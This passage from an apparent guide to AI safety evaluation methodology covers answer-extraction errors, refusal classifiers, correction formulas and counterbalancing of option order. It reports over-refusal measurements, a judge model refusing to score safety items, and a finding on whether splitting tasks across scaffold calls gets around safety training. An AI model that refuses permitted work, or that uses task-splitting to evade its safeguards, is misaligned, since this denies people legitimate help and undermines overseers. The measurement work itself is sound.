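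### Testers who disagreed about one model

Extraction can also make the same model appear to perform differently across tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a joint exercise from October and November 2024, in which government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K. All three gave the model eight solved examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

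American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, and their results differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The report doesn't separate the effect of parsing from that of the token limits. If each institute had tested a different model, a reader could easily have mistaken the original gap for a difference in ability between the models.

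Gringras found a much larger error while trying ready-made scaffolds. A bug in the text pattern produced a false gap of 48 percentage points on factual questions about AI. According to the forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the scores looked plausible, and Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw replies next to their scores.

How often extraction fails can vary with the service a tester uses to reach a model. In Gringras's main experiment, the extractor failed on 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice replies through the provider OpenRouter and on 0.6% of those through either of Google's own services. The OpenRouter calls had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have contributed to the difference.

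### What to do with unparsed answers

When the extractor finds no answer, testers usually count the reply as wrong, drop it, or fill in a random option, and they often don't state in their papers which they did. According to Nowak and colleagues, random filling is the standard fallback for multiple-choice benchmarks.

Suppose a test has 500 "values" items and 500 "knowledge" items, each with two options. The "knowledge" replies are longer, so the extractor fails on 100 of those replies but only 20 of the "values" replies. Among the replies the extractor parses, the model picks the bad option 10% of the time in both categories, which is 48 of 480 "values" replies and 40 of 400 "knowledge" replies.

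| Treatment of unparsed replies | "Values" | "Knowledge" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as bad | 13.6% | 28.0% | 14.4 points |
| Drop | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Fill in a random option | 11.6% | 18.0% | 6.4 points |

A researcher who counts unparsed replies as bad would conclude that missing knowledge is a major cause of the model's failures, but would find no difference if they dropped those replies.

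Dropping the unparsed replies gives the right result only if they resemble the parsed ones. The model may ramble most on the questions it most often gets wrong. If it picked the bad option in 60 of the 100 unparsed "knowledge" replies, its true rate in that category would be (40 + 60) / 500, or 20%. Dropping those replies would then hide a real difference of ten points, assuming that the unparsed "values" replies are no worse than the parsed ones. The table would look the same whether or not the unparsed replies were worse, so the tester has to read them to find out.

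Changing how failed extractions were counted reversed a result in Gringras's data. The extractor failed on 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the model answered multiple-choice questions directly, and on 3.4% when it ran in a scaffold with simple tools. Counting these failures as unsafe made the scaffold look harmful, with a 1.6-point drop in safety, while excluding them made it look slightly helpful, with a 0.6-point gain. Gringras recommends reporting both figures, as medical researchers do when patients don't complete their assigned treatment.

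Unparsed replies can also raise a score. In Gringras's comparison of formats, the extractor failed on ten multiple-choice replies, and the scoring counted five of them as successfully resisting the user's opinion.

### Is sensitivity to wording mostly a scoring error?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. In the most striking result, Gemma 2's accuracy on science questions was steady across templates when a judge model read the replies.

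Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on the same questions. For MATH, a parser that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge model's.

This is good evidence that bad scoring can create apparent sensitivity to wording. But average scores can stay stable while many individual results change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. When people marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. For GPQA, the figure was only 52%. The template therefore changed the result on about a quarter of the questions overall, which matters when diagnosing errors on individual questions, although Hua and colleagues see this as high agreement.

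The templates also varied the instructions and the labels, not the order of the options, so the experiment doesn't show that order effects are scoring errors. Other studies suggest that they aren't:

- Wang and colleagues read the written answers with a classifier that was over 99% accurate on test replies. Reordering the options still changed the answers more than typos or swapped words did.
- Nowak and colleagues found that dashes and matching to the option text cut the variance between option orders to about a third on average, but didn't remove it.

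Parser errors are also unlikely to explain response-word effects. A parser would have to lose negative verdicts far more often than affirmative ones to produce GPT-5.6 Luna's excess of affirmative verdicts in Huang's balanced design. In Gringras's comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions, the extractor failed on only 0.5% of the multiple-choice replies, too few to explain gaps of 5 to 20 points, although the open-ended answers had a different scorer.

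Hua and colleagues are therefore probably right about much of the variation in average scores between paraphrased prompts, especially under probability scoring. But their result doesn't justify skipping the balancing of option order or of what "yes" means.

### Checking the extractor by hand

The best protection is to read a sample of the replies next to the recorded answers. The sample has to cover each *cell*, meaning each combination of model, cause category, language and answer format, because an overall error rate of 2% could come from a rate of 20% in a single cell. A practical routine has five steps:

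1. Before comparing categories, choose the readout and the treatment of unparsed replies. Save every full reply, and note whether it reached the token limit.
2. In each cell, draw random samples from the unparsed replies, the replies recorded as bad and the replies recorded as acceptable. Checking only the unparsed replies would miss errors like those in Qwen3 32B's scores.
3. Ask two people to write down which option each reply chooses, or that it chooses none. They should not see the recorded answer or the cause category.
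4. Compare their readings with the recorded answers, and weight each sample by its group's share of the cell.
5. If the extractor needs repair, test the new version on fresh replies, since it may fit only the ones that exposed the fault.

For example, a cell might contain 500 replies, of which 50 are unparsed. The readers find a clear choice in 30 of those 50. They also check 100 of the 450 parsed replies, sampled in proportion to the numbers recorded as bad and as acceptable. They find two errors, which suggests about nine among all 450. The extractor therefore missed or misread about 39 of the 500 answers, or 7.8%. The tester should report this figure for each cell, along with the share of unparsed replies and the share that reached the token limit.

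The sample also has to be large enough for the size of the difference being explained. If the readers find no errors in 100 randomly chosen replies, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and with 30 replies it could be nearly 10%. Finding no errors in 30 replies per cell therefore can't rule out extraction errors as the cause of a five-point difference between two categories.

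## How do errors in detecting refusals create false causes?

Sometimes the extractor finds no answer because the model declined to give one. If a model responds to the shop assistant question with "I'd rather not advise on this", it has picked neither option. The reply states nothing false and doesn't recommend keeping the money, so it is neither wrong nor unethical. Refusing may still be a fault, for example when the request is harmless, but it needs a different remedy from a wrong or unethical answer.

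Many tests have no category for this third outcome. In a typical safety test, the model receives a harmful request, and any reply that the refusal classifier doesn't flag counts as compliance. If the classifier misses a refusal, the test counts it as an unethical answer. On a harmless request, the same error makes the model look more helpful than it is. The opposite error, flagging a compliant reply as a refusal, hides harmful answers on harmful requests and exaggerates the model's caution on harmless ones.

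The type of question also doesn't show whether a reply is safe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk of a question from the safety of the reply. An exchange is safe if a dangerous question gets a clean refusal, and an innocent-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer.

### Replies that are hard to classify

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model to write a fake five-star review. The simplest refusal classifier is a keyword list, which counts the reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise.

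| Reply | Keyword list records | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "Honest reviews from your regulars would serve you better." | Compliance | Refused indirectly |
| A polite note asking customers to leave honest reviews | Compliance | Complied in part |
| "I cannot recommend this, but here it is: Best pasta in town!" | Refusal | Complied after a disclaimer |
| "Do you have a real customer's comments I could use?" | Compliance | Asked a clarifying question |
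| An empty reply | Compliance | Unknown |

How partial compliance is counted can change a score considerably. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 requests that look harmful but aren't. A judge model sorted the replies into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5% when only full compliance counted as success and 99.7% when partial compliance counted too.

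Zhang and colleagues also count safe partial compliance as a success on harmful requests. A model that safely but only partially complied with every request would therefore score 100% on both safety and helpfulness, so a tester needs to see the three shares separately.

Yang and colleagues warn that guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe content, may, like keyword lists, misjudge replies that combine a refusal with unsafe help. Clarifying questions are also hard to score, because the model may help or refuse once the user responds, and a test that stops after one reply doesn't show which.

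"Cannot be determined" is the right answer to ambiguous items on the bias benchmark BBQ, even though it sounds evasive. In Gringras's comparison of question formats, a classifier labelled 320 of 600 open-ended BBQ answers as hedging. The models had also answered ambiguous items 320 times, so most or all of the hedges may have been correct. Counting them as refusals would put the refusal rate above 50%.

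An empty reply may have a purely technical cause. Gringras excluded 625 empty replies from the main scaffold experiment, 519 of which had reached the output limit. A keyword list would have counted all 625 as compliance.

Most of these cases are easier to classify if the tester records separately whether the model declined and whether the reply contains the harmful content. The disclaimer followed by a fake review then gets a yes on both. Some replies will remain unclear, and Yang and colleagues label these "disputed" instead of forcing them into "safe" or "unsafe".

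### Keyword lists compared with judge models

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, compared three refusal classifiers with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Two people labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance. They agreed on 90.5% of the replies and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant replies.

The first classifier was a list of 31 phrases. The second was GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained for the task. The third was a judge model that other researchers had trained to recognise refusals. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

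| | Keyword list | GPT-4o | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals found, out of 94 | 53 | 84 | 87 |
| Compliant replies flagged by mistake, out of 106 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Precision | 93.0% | 97.7% | 87.0% |
| Recall | 56.4% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Specificity | 96.2% | 98.1% | 87.7% |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are refusals, which for the keyword list is 53 out of 57. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real refusals that the classifier flags, here 53 out of 94. *Specificity* is the share of compliant replies that it leaves unflagged, here 102 out of 106.

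*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The keyword list matched the human labels on 155 of the 200 replies, or 77.5%. People labelled 47% of the replies as refusals and the list flagged 28.5%, so the two would match by chance on 0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715, or 51.3%, of replies. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or 0.54.

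The keyword list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. A tester who looked only at precision would still think the list was excellent, because nearly every response it flags is a refusal.

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three, but Quan and colleagues used the trained judge for their roughly 20,000 replies because it was much cheaper to run. They note that the judge's kappa of 0.80 is close to the 0.81 between the two people. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because it was scored against labels both people had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes than either person's own.

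The best classifier also depends on how common refusals are. In this sample, the trained judge flagged 50% of the replies, close to the true 47%, because its 7 misses and 13 false alarms partly cancelled out. If only 5% of replies were refusals, the trained judge would flag about 16% of replies at the same error rates, and the keyword list about 6%. The list's estimate would be closer to the truth, although fewer than half of the replies it flagged would be refusals. Precision measured on one test is therefore a poor guide to precision on a test with a different refusal rate.

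With about six replies per model, the sample is also too small to show whether the classifiers work equally well for every model. A keyword list will detect refusals much better in a model that usually declines with "I'm sorry" than in one that changes the subject.

When refusals are very common, a few undetected refusals can account for most of the apparent failures. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) gave their Brazilian Portuguese model 218 harmful requests. A simple rule flagged all but six of the replies as refusals, which implied a harmful compliance rate of 2.8%. When the researchers read those six replies, they found four refusals in unexpected wording and one real failure, which lowered the rate to 0.46%.

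This audit covered only the replies that the rule had not flagged. If the model had apologised and then helped with a harmful request, the reply would have been among the 212 flagged ones, and the audit would have missed it. The 0.46% is therefore best read as a minimum.

Researchers who use a model as the judge must also choose its instructions, and that choice can change the results. Menezes and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang with 400 harmful requests and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points.

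### How missed refusals become a false cause

Suppose a tester wants to know whether deference to the user makes a model more willing to help with unethical requests. In the "values" category, users make the request. In the "deference" category, they also insist that the request is fine. The model refuses 40% of the requests in both categories, so the insistence has no effect on the model's behaviour.

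But it does affect how the model words its refusals. The model refuses plain requests bluntly ("I can't help with that") and requests from insistent users gently ("It might be worth talking to her first"). We can assume that a keyword list catches 90% of the blunt refusals and 56.4% of the gentle ones. The second figure is the recall that Quan and colleagues measured, and it is probably too high for gentle refusals because their sample included blunt ones too. We can also assume that the list mistakes 3.8% of compliant replies for refusals in both categories, based on their specificity of 96.2%.

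| | "Values" | "Deference" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that the list catches | 0.40 × 0.90 = 36.0% | 0.40 × 0.564 = 22.6% |
| Compliant replies flagged by mistake | 0.60 × 0.038 = 2.3% | 0.60 × 0.038 = 2.3% |
| Measured refusal rate | 38% | 25% |
| Measured compliance rate | 62% | 75% |
| True compliance rate | 60% | 60% |

Pressure from insistent users only made the model's refusals more polite, but the tester would report that it raised compliance by 13 points and conclude that the model gives in to pressure.

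### Recovering the true rate

If the tester knows the classifier's error rates, they can work backwards. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *m* the measured rate, *Se* the sensitivity (recall) and *Sp* the specificity. The measured rate consists of the refusals that the classifier catches and the compliant replies that it flags by mistake:

*m* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *r* gives

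*r* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For "values", this is (0.383 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.962 − 1), and for "deference", it is (0.248 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.564 + 0.962 − 1). Both come to 40%, and the false difference disappears.

The formula works here because it uses each category's own sensitivity. If the tester had used the average sensitivity of 73.2% for both, the corrected refusal rates would be about 50% and 30%, and the false gap would grow from 13 points to 19. Correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting at all, so people have to label a sample of replies from each category to measure its error rates.

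Those samples also have to be reasonably large. A recall of 56.4% measured on 94 refusals has a 95% interval of about 46% to 66%. As recall rises across that interval, the corrected rate for "deference" falls from 50% to 34%, and this range doesn't include chance variation in the measured rate.

The formula is undefined when *Se* + *Sp* equals 1, because the classifier then flags refusals and compliant replies at the same rate and its output carries no information. Near that point, the small denominator magnifies every error. The formula can also produce impossible results. If the keyword list flagged only 2% of replies, below its usual false-alarm rate, the corrected refusal rate would be −3%. The formula corrects only the overall rate and doesn't show which replies the classifier got wrong.

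When error rates are equal in both categories, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. For the keyword list, this factor is 0.526, so a real gap of 20 points would be measured as about 10.5 points.

When refusal detection is only the first step in a longer calculation, a simulation can replace the formula. Quan and colleagues randomly changed their refusal labels according to the trained judge's error rates, recalculated their final score, and repeated this 10,000 times. The errors moved the final score by at most 1.5 points, partly because later steps filtered out many of the missed refusals. But they applied one set of error rates to all 32 models, so the simulation can't reveal a bias against a model that refuses in an unusual way.

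Even when a tester detects every refusal, the rate of bad answers depends on whether refusals are included in the total. Suppose a model refuses 40% of "values" items and 5% of "knowledge" items, and 20% of the answers it does give are bad in both categories. Bad answers then make up 12% of all "values" items and 19% of all "knowledge" items. The 20% rate is how often the model's answers are bad when it gives one, while the 12% and 19% rates are how often a user would receive a bad answer. A tester who reports only the 12% and 19% rates could mistake a difference in refusals for a difference in values or knowledge.

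### Five findings under two scoring methods

Gringras's scaffold experiment shows how much the choice of refusal classifier can change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals with a keyword rule, although the registered plan specified a judge model. Gringras later scored the same 11,622 replies with a judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, and only one of five exploratory findings remained largely unchanged.

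| Finding, as Gringras names it | Keyword rule | Judge model | Gringras's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, map-reduce compared with direct | −15.3 points | −13.7 points | Consistent |
| Agreement collapse (exact three-way agreement) | −28.6 points | 0.0 points | Reversed |
| DeepSeek boundary softening | −14.2 points | +3.6 points | Reversed |
| Information leakage in the scaffold's intermediate calls | 39.3% | 4.4% | Mostly a scoring artefact |
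| Differences in "safety architecture" | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests | Refined |

Gringras concludes that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. That count is slightly high, because the "agreement collapse" disappeared but didn't change direction, and the last finding partly held up. The last finding concerns the ratio of a model's refusal rate in intermediate calls to its refusal rate in final answers. On clear-cut requests, this ratio was 0.66 for DeepSeek, 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.29 for GPT-5.2. On borderline requests, it was between 0.06 and 0.10 for all three.

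Under the keyword rule, the intermediate calls seemed to leak information in 160 of 407 cases, but the judge found leaks in only 18. The higher count would have been the most alarming result to a reader looking for a cause, because it suggests that splitting up a task gets around a model's safety training.

Gringras attributes the keyword rule's errors to the long reasoning that scaffolds produce, which the rule can mistake for partial compliance. Its error rate would then depend on the scaffold, which is the variable under study. Even the consistent finding shows signs of this. The rule showed a larger change under map-reduce than the judge did, but if it had made the same errors with and without map-reduce, its change should have been smaller than the judge's.

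The judge's labels may also be wrong. When GPT-5.2 rescored the originals in a check of 200 answers, kappa was 0.93 for BBQ and 0.95 for TruthfulQA, but only 0.49 for the items that test whether a model refuses the right requests. The scorer mainly has to identify the chosen option on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while judging a refusal takes more interpretation.

The 0.49 comes from only 50 replies, in a sample weighted towards long ones, which may be harder to classify. On a sample of 3,451 records, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with Gemini on 94.7% of the refusal labels, with a kappa of 0.86. The larger sample is better evidence about typical replies, but two judges can make the same mistake, and neither check compared the refusal labels with human ones.

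### When the judge refuses

A judge model can itself refuse to score a reply. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score replies to a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The set included six safety questions, and Claude refused to score any reply to two of them.

Anthropic's service returned the refusal as a normal response instead of an error message, so the scoring program kept running and averaged the four remaining scores. Menezes and colleagues searched their older files and found the same gap in all eight earlier reports that used this test. None of those reports had mentioned that the safety score was based on four items.

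Claude refused to judge the same two items for every model, so the models were still compared on the same questions. A comparison between cause categories would be less reliable, because a judge is most likely to refuse the most sensitive items. Suppose that, over many runs, a model gives bad answers 10% of the time on the four milder items and 40% of the time on the two harsher ones. Its true rate is 20%, but the measured rate would be 10% if the judge refused the harsher items, making the model's values look twice as good as they are.

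Menezes and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge refuses on each item, alongside the average score. A tester can then have people, or a different judge, score the unscored replies before comparing the categories.

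## How should items be randomised and counterbalanced?

A tester can deal with most layout effects before querying the model, but can check the readout only after the model has answered. Randomisation sets each item's layout by chance. Counterbalancing arranges the items so that each format feature, such as the letter A, goes with the bad option equally often in every cause category.

The procedure below uses an invented test of 300 items, with 100 each for "values", "knowledge" and "deference". Each item has four options, one of which is the bad option.

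### Auditing the items

The first step is to count which features already go with the bad option. The audit of the invented test might look like this:

| Items out of 100 | "Values" | "Knowledge" | "Deference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad option at A / B / C / D, listed in that order | 52 / 20 / 18 / 10 | 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10 / 15 / 25 / 50 |
| Bad option is the longest | 14 | 26 | 43 |
| Bad option begins with "No" | 31 | 2 | 6 |

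By chance, the bad option would appear at each letter in about 25 items and be the longest option in about 25. With these items, a model that tends to pick A would look unethical, and one that tends to pick long options would look deferential. Reordering the options fixes only the imbalance in the first row. To fix the other two, the tester has to rewrite options, for example by shortening the long ones.

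Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, audited their own test of cultural values. Each item offers two acceptable courses of action, and a model's score is how often it picks the one on the "counted" side, such as the secular side of a sacred-secular scale. A word-based rule could identify the counted option in 141 of the 225 items, and the counted option came second in 129 of those. The second options were also longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contained hedging words almost twice as often. A model that slightly preferred second, longer or more cautious options would therefore have seemed to hold the counted values.

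The audit also found a duplicated item and four spellings of the two scale names, which a program would have treated as four categories if it didn't standardise them. The researchers kept the options in a fixed order for their main run despite the lopsided placement, because a pilot had found no substantial order effects. They no longer have a record of how many items or models the pilot used, so nobody can tell how large an effect it could have missed.

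If a language model wrote the items, a program should shuffle the options afterwards. Asking the model to leave out the option letters doesn't help. In the experiments in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, doing so moved the correct answers further towards the first position.

### Choosing the orders

The next decision is how many orders to use for each item.

| Design | Calls per four-option item | What it balances | What it leaves |
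|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | Position, on average over many items | Chance imbalances; no flip rate |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | A steady pull towards the top or the bottom | A pull towards the ends or the middle |
| Four rotations | 4 | Every option at every position | Neighbours; letter tied to position |
| All orders | 24 | Positions and neighbours | Letter tied to position |

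With one random order per item, the number of bad options at A in a category of 100 will usually fall between 17 and 33. If the model decides 20% of items by letter, as in the earlier worked example, this imbalance typically shifts the difference between two categories by about one percentage point. That is often tolerable, but a tester can remove the imbalance with no extra effort by placing the bad option at each letter equally often.

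Using all orders would take 7,200 calls for the 300 items. With ten options, each item would have more than 3.6 million orders.

Reversing the option order requires only two orderings per item, but it may not remove all of a model's letter preference. Suppose a model gives the option at A a bonus of 3 points and every other option a penalty of 1. An option that moves from A to D averages (3 − 1)/2 = +1, while an option that moves from B to C averages −1, so the two options at the ends keep an advantage. If the bonuses fall steadily from A to D (3, 1, −1, −3), they cancel completely. Ok and colleagues confirmed both results by adding artificial preferences to models' scores. They also estimated that, on four-option tests, about half of a model's own letter preference remains after reversal on average.

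Rotating the options puts each one in every position but keeps them in the same circular order. In the radiator question, "heat" and "light" are neighbours in three of the four rotations, and "heat" and "solar" are never neighbours. This could matter if a model confuses similar options more easily when they are next to each other.

The fixed sequence seems to matter little for measuring an overall flip rate. Ok and colleagues compared rotations with other sets of four orders that also place each option once at each position. The average flip rate was 37.7% for the rotations and 38.2% for the other sets. But about one in ten of the items that were stable over the rotations flipped under another such set, so four rotations can't show that a particular item is unaffected by order.

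A tester who is worried that the order of neighbouring options affects the answer can use a Williams square instead, which takes the same number of calls. Its orders for options 1 to 4 are 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each option appears in each position once and directly follows each other option once. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a ten-option version to vary the order in which 16 models saw ten approaches to psychotherapy.

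For longer lists, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) gives a general recipe. Number the *K* options and the *K* positions from 0, and draw two random shuffles of these numbers, *b* and *c*. In order *s*, position *j* shows option

*b*((*c*ⱼ + *s*) mod *K*)

where "mod *K*" means starting again from 0 after *K* − 1. As *s* runs from 0 to *K* − 1, each position works its way through the whole list, so every option appears at every position once. If *c* leaves the positions in sequence, the result is an ordinary set of rotations. The shuffles come from a random seed fixed for each question, so every model sees the same orders.

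Drawing many random orders balances positions less evenly than using a balanced square. *Maya a1* (2026) used 24 random orders for questions with 12 options, but it used the same 24 for every question. The correct answers to harder questions therefore fell in some positions more often than in others, and the analysis had to adjust for difficulty. Separate draws for each question, or a balanced square, would have avoided most of this problem.

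### Dealing the items to the rotations

Within each category, the tester can assign the rotations as follows:

1. Shuffle each item's options once, then rotate them until the bad option comes first. This is rotation 1. Rotations 2, 3 and 4 put the bad option second, third and last.
2. Shuffle the 100 items and deal them into four groups of 25. If the items differ in an obvious way, such as topic, deal each topic separately.
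3. Assign the rotations with the Latin square below, in which each rotation appears once in every row and every column.
4. Repeat for the other categories.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (25 items) | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Rotation 4 |
| Group 2 (25 items) | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Rotation 4 | Rotation 1 |
| Group 3 (25 items) | Rotation 3 | Rotation 4 | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 |
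| Group 4 (25 items) | Rotation 4 | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 |

In every round, the bad option is at each position in exactly 25 items per category, so a tester with a small budget can stop after any round and still have balanced categories. After four rounds, each item has appeared in all four rotations. Because every round includes all four rotations, the design also protects against a model that changes during the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Huang's experiment.

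Psychologists use similar squares with people. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) divided 60 reasoning problems into four groups of 15 for its human participants, so that none of them saw the same problem in two tasks.

### Separating the letter from the position

None of the designs so far separates the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times in 50 questions. To correct this, the developers asked each question with the options in their original order, reversed and rotated, then took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of two answers. The vote can reduce the lean towards D, but it doesn't show whether the letter or the position caused that lean. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of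 Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same ambiguity about models that avoided D.

To separate the two, the tester has to remap the labels, so that a letter no longer belongs to one position. Four versions of each item are enough:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | A. heat | B. light | C. solar | D. electrical |
| Version 2 | C. light | D. heat | A. electrical | B. solar |
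| Version 3 | D. solar | C. electrical | B. heat | A. light |
| Version 4 | B. electrical | A. solar | D. light | C. heat |

The four orders form a Graeco-Latin square, in which each option appears once in every position and once with every letter, and each letter appears once in every position. Across the four orders, a model that always picks the option listed first would answer A, C, D and B, while a model that always picks A would choose the options listed first, third, last and second. The orders are not rotations, because no way of assigning letters to four rotations achieves this balance.

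These odd-looking lists can lower accuracy, as shuffled letters did for GPT-3.5, so running them as a separate condition is safer than replacing the standard format. A program must also translate each letter back into the content it stood for before combining the answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this. A mistake in that translation would create a new artefact, so the tester should first try the program on made-up replies with known answers.

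### What 300 calls and 3,600 calls can show

| Plan for 300 items | Calls | What it gives | What it can't give |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rotation per item | 300 | Balanced averages for each category | A flip rate |
| Four rotations in each of three wordings | 3,600 | Balanced averages, and flips by order and by wording for every item | Letter effects separate from position effects |

The smaller plan is enough to test whether a model picks more bad options in one category than in another. It can't show whether the model would still give a particular bad answer if the options were reordered, so it is a weak basis for diagnosing causes item by item. A plan with four rotations and one wording takes 1,200 calls and gives a flip rate for order alone.

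The larger plan makes 3,600 calls but covers only 300 items, so its category averages are less precise than 3,600 independent answers would give. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models 30 times on each of 225 items. They calculate that treating each model's 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. A tester who cares only about category averages should usually spend extra money on new items.

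If the number of items is fixed, running each item in different orders is usually more useful than repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. At the same cost of $6.38, it agreed with people 60.9% of the time when all its samples used one order and 62.5% when they were spread over different orders. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains are small, but repeats can do little about a bias that is the same every time. In Didenko and colleagues' own study, the 30 runs of each item gave almost identical answers, so swapping the options in half of them would have revealed any order effect without adding runs.

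### Items that cannot be rotated

Some items lose their meaning when a program reorders them, so the tester has to mark them during the audit.

An ordered scale such as "never, rarely, often, always" makes sense only forwards or backwards. The tester can show half of each category's scale items in each direction, or show every item in both. Neither method removes a pull towards the middle, because "rarely" is always second or third. On numerical ratings, the tester can also swap the meanings of the two ends. When Huang did this in his ratings of the moral dilemmas, the typical spread between equivalent forms was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, far smaller than the largest yes-no biases.

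Hanna and Feng counted 78 items with an option like "all of the above" or "none of the above" among 1,140 MMLU questions. Such an option has to stay last while the other three rotate, which takes three calls. If it is the bad option, the bad answer is always last, so the tester should report those items separately. The tester can instead write out what the option means, for example "heat, light and electrical", and then place it in any position.

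An option such as "both A and B" becomes false when the answers it refers to move to other letters. Naming the answers, as in "both heat and light", fixes this. If an option makes sense only after another, as in "the same, but only with the customer's consent", the tester should rewrite it to stand alone or leave the item out of the rotations.

Yes/no items need the eight-version design described earlier, which crosses the direction of the question, the printed order and neutral labels.

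### Wordings, a neutral option and open answers

The larger plan needs three equivalent wordings of each item. Each category should get the same kinds of wording changes, since otherwise the wording can create a difference between categories. Huang wrote 12 versions of his "approve" and "oppose" pair for each dilemma, which show how much the measured bias varies with incidental phrasing.

Translating an item changes it more than paraphrasing it does. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that the choice rates of eight models moved by about 20 percentage points on average when the same 18 dilemmas appeared in English. All categories should therefore use the same language or mix of languages.

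A "cannot say" option belongs in a separate condition, because it can reveal indecision but can also attract models that would otherwise give a sound answer. The tester runs the same items with and without it and changes nothing else. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* applies this principle by varying the number of options from 4 to 151. Each longer list contains all of the shorter one, so any change must come from the added options. With a fifth option, it takes five rotations to put every option in every position once. Keeping "cannot say" last takes fewer rotations, but then a preference for the last option will look like indecision.

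An open-ended version of some items, such as 25 per category, shows what the model answers when it has no letters to choose from. If a judge model classifies these replies, its answer options also need counterbalancing. Huang swapped the order of the judge's options, gave them neutral labels and repeated the judgments. None of this changed the verdict on any reply in which the model had committed to an answer.

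### Controls for noise, letters and general ability

Repeating a prompt measures how much answers vary when nothing changes. Answers can vary even at temperature zero. According to Didenko and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. The replies became identical only when the lab used software that removes the effect of processing requests together. For a fair test, the tester should compare two calls that use the same order with two calls that use different orders, as Ok and colleagues did with OpenAI's models.

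Content-free items measure how strongly a model favours particular letters and positions. They can be made of random words, as in the NonsenseQA test by Nowak and colleagues, but should omit the solved examples, which some models copied in that test. If the real test needs examples, their correct answers should be spread evenly over the positions and be the same for every category. A strong preference on content-free items is only a warning of possible bias in the real test, since a model may ignore letters on any item where it has a clear view.

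Capability items, such as arithmetic problems, test whether an effect is specific to safety. If a new instruction raises the bad-answer rate on "values" and lowers arithmetic scores just as much, a general disruption is a simpler explanation than a change of values. The capability items have to be about as difficult for the model as the safety items. Answers to easy items rarely change under almost any change of format, so using them would make a general disruption look specific to "values".

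For the 300-item test, a modest set of additions might cost:

| Addition | Calls |
|---|---|
| One identical repeat of each item | 300 |
| "Cannot say" added to each item, one order each | 300 |
| Open-ended version of 25 items per category | 75 |
| 400 content-free items, one call each | 400 |
| 100 capability items in four rotations | 400 |
| Total | 1,475 |

The 400 content-free items measure each letter's share of the answers to within about four percentage points. The open-ended answers also need either 75 calls to a judge model or a person to read them.

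### SCOPE: placing answers where the model rarely looks

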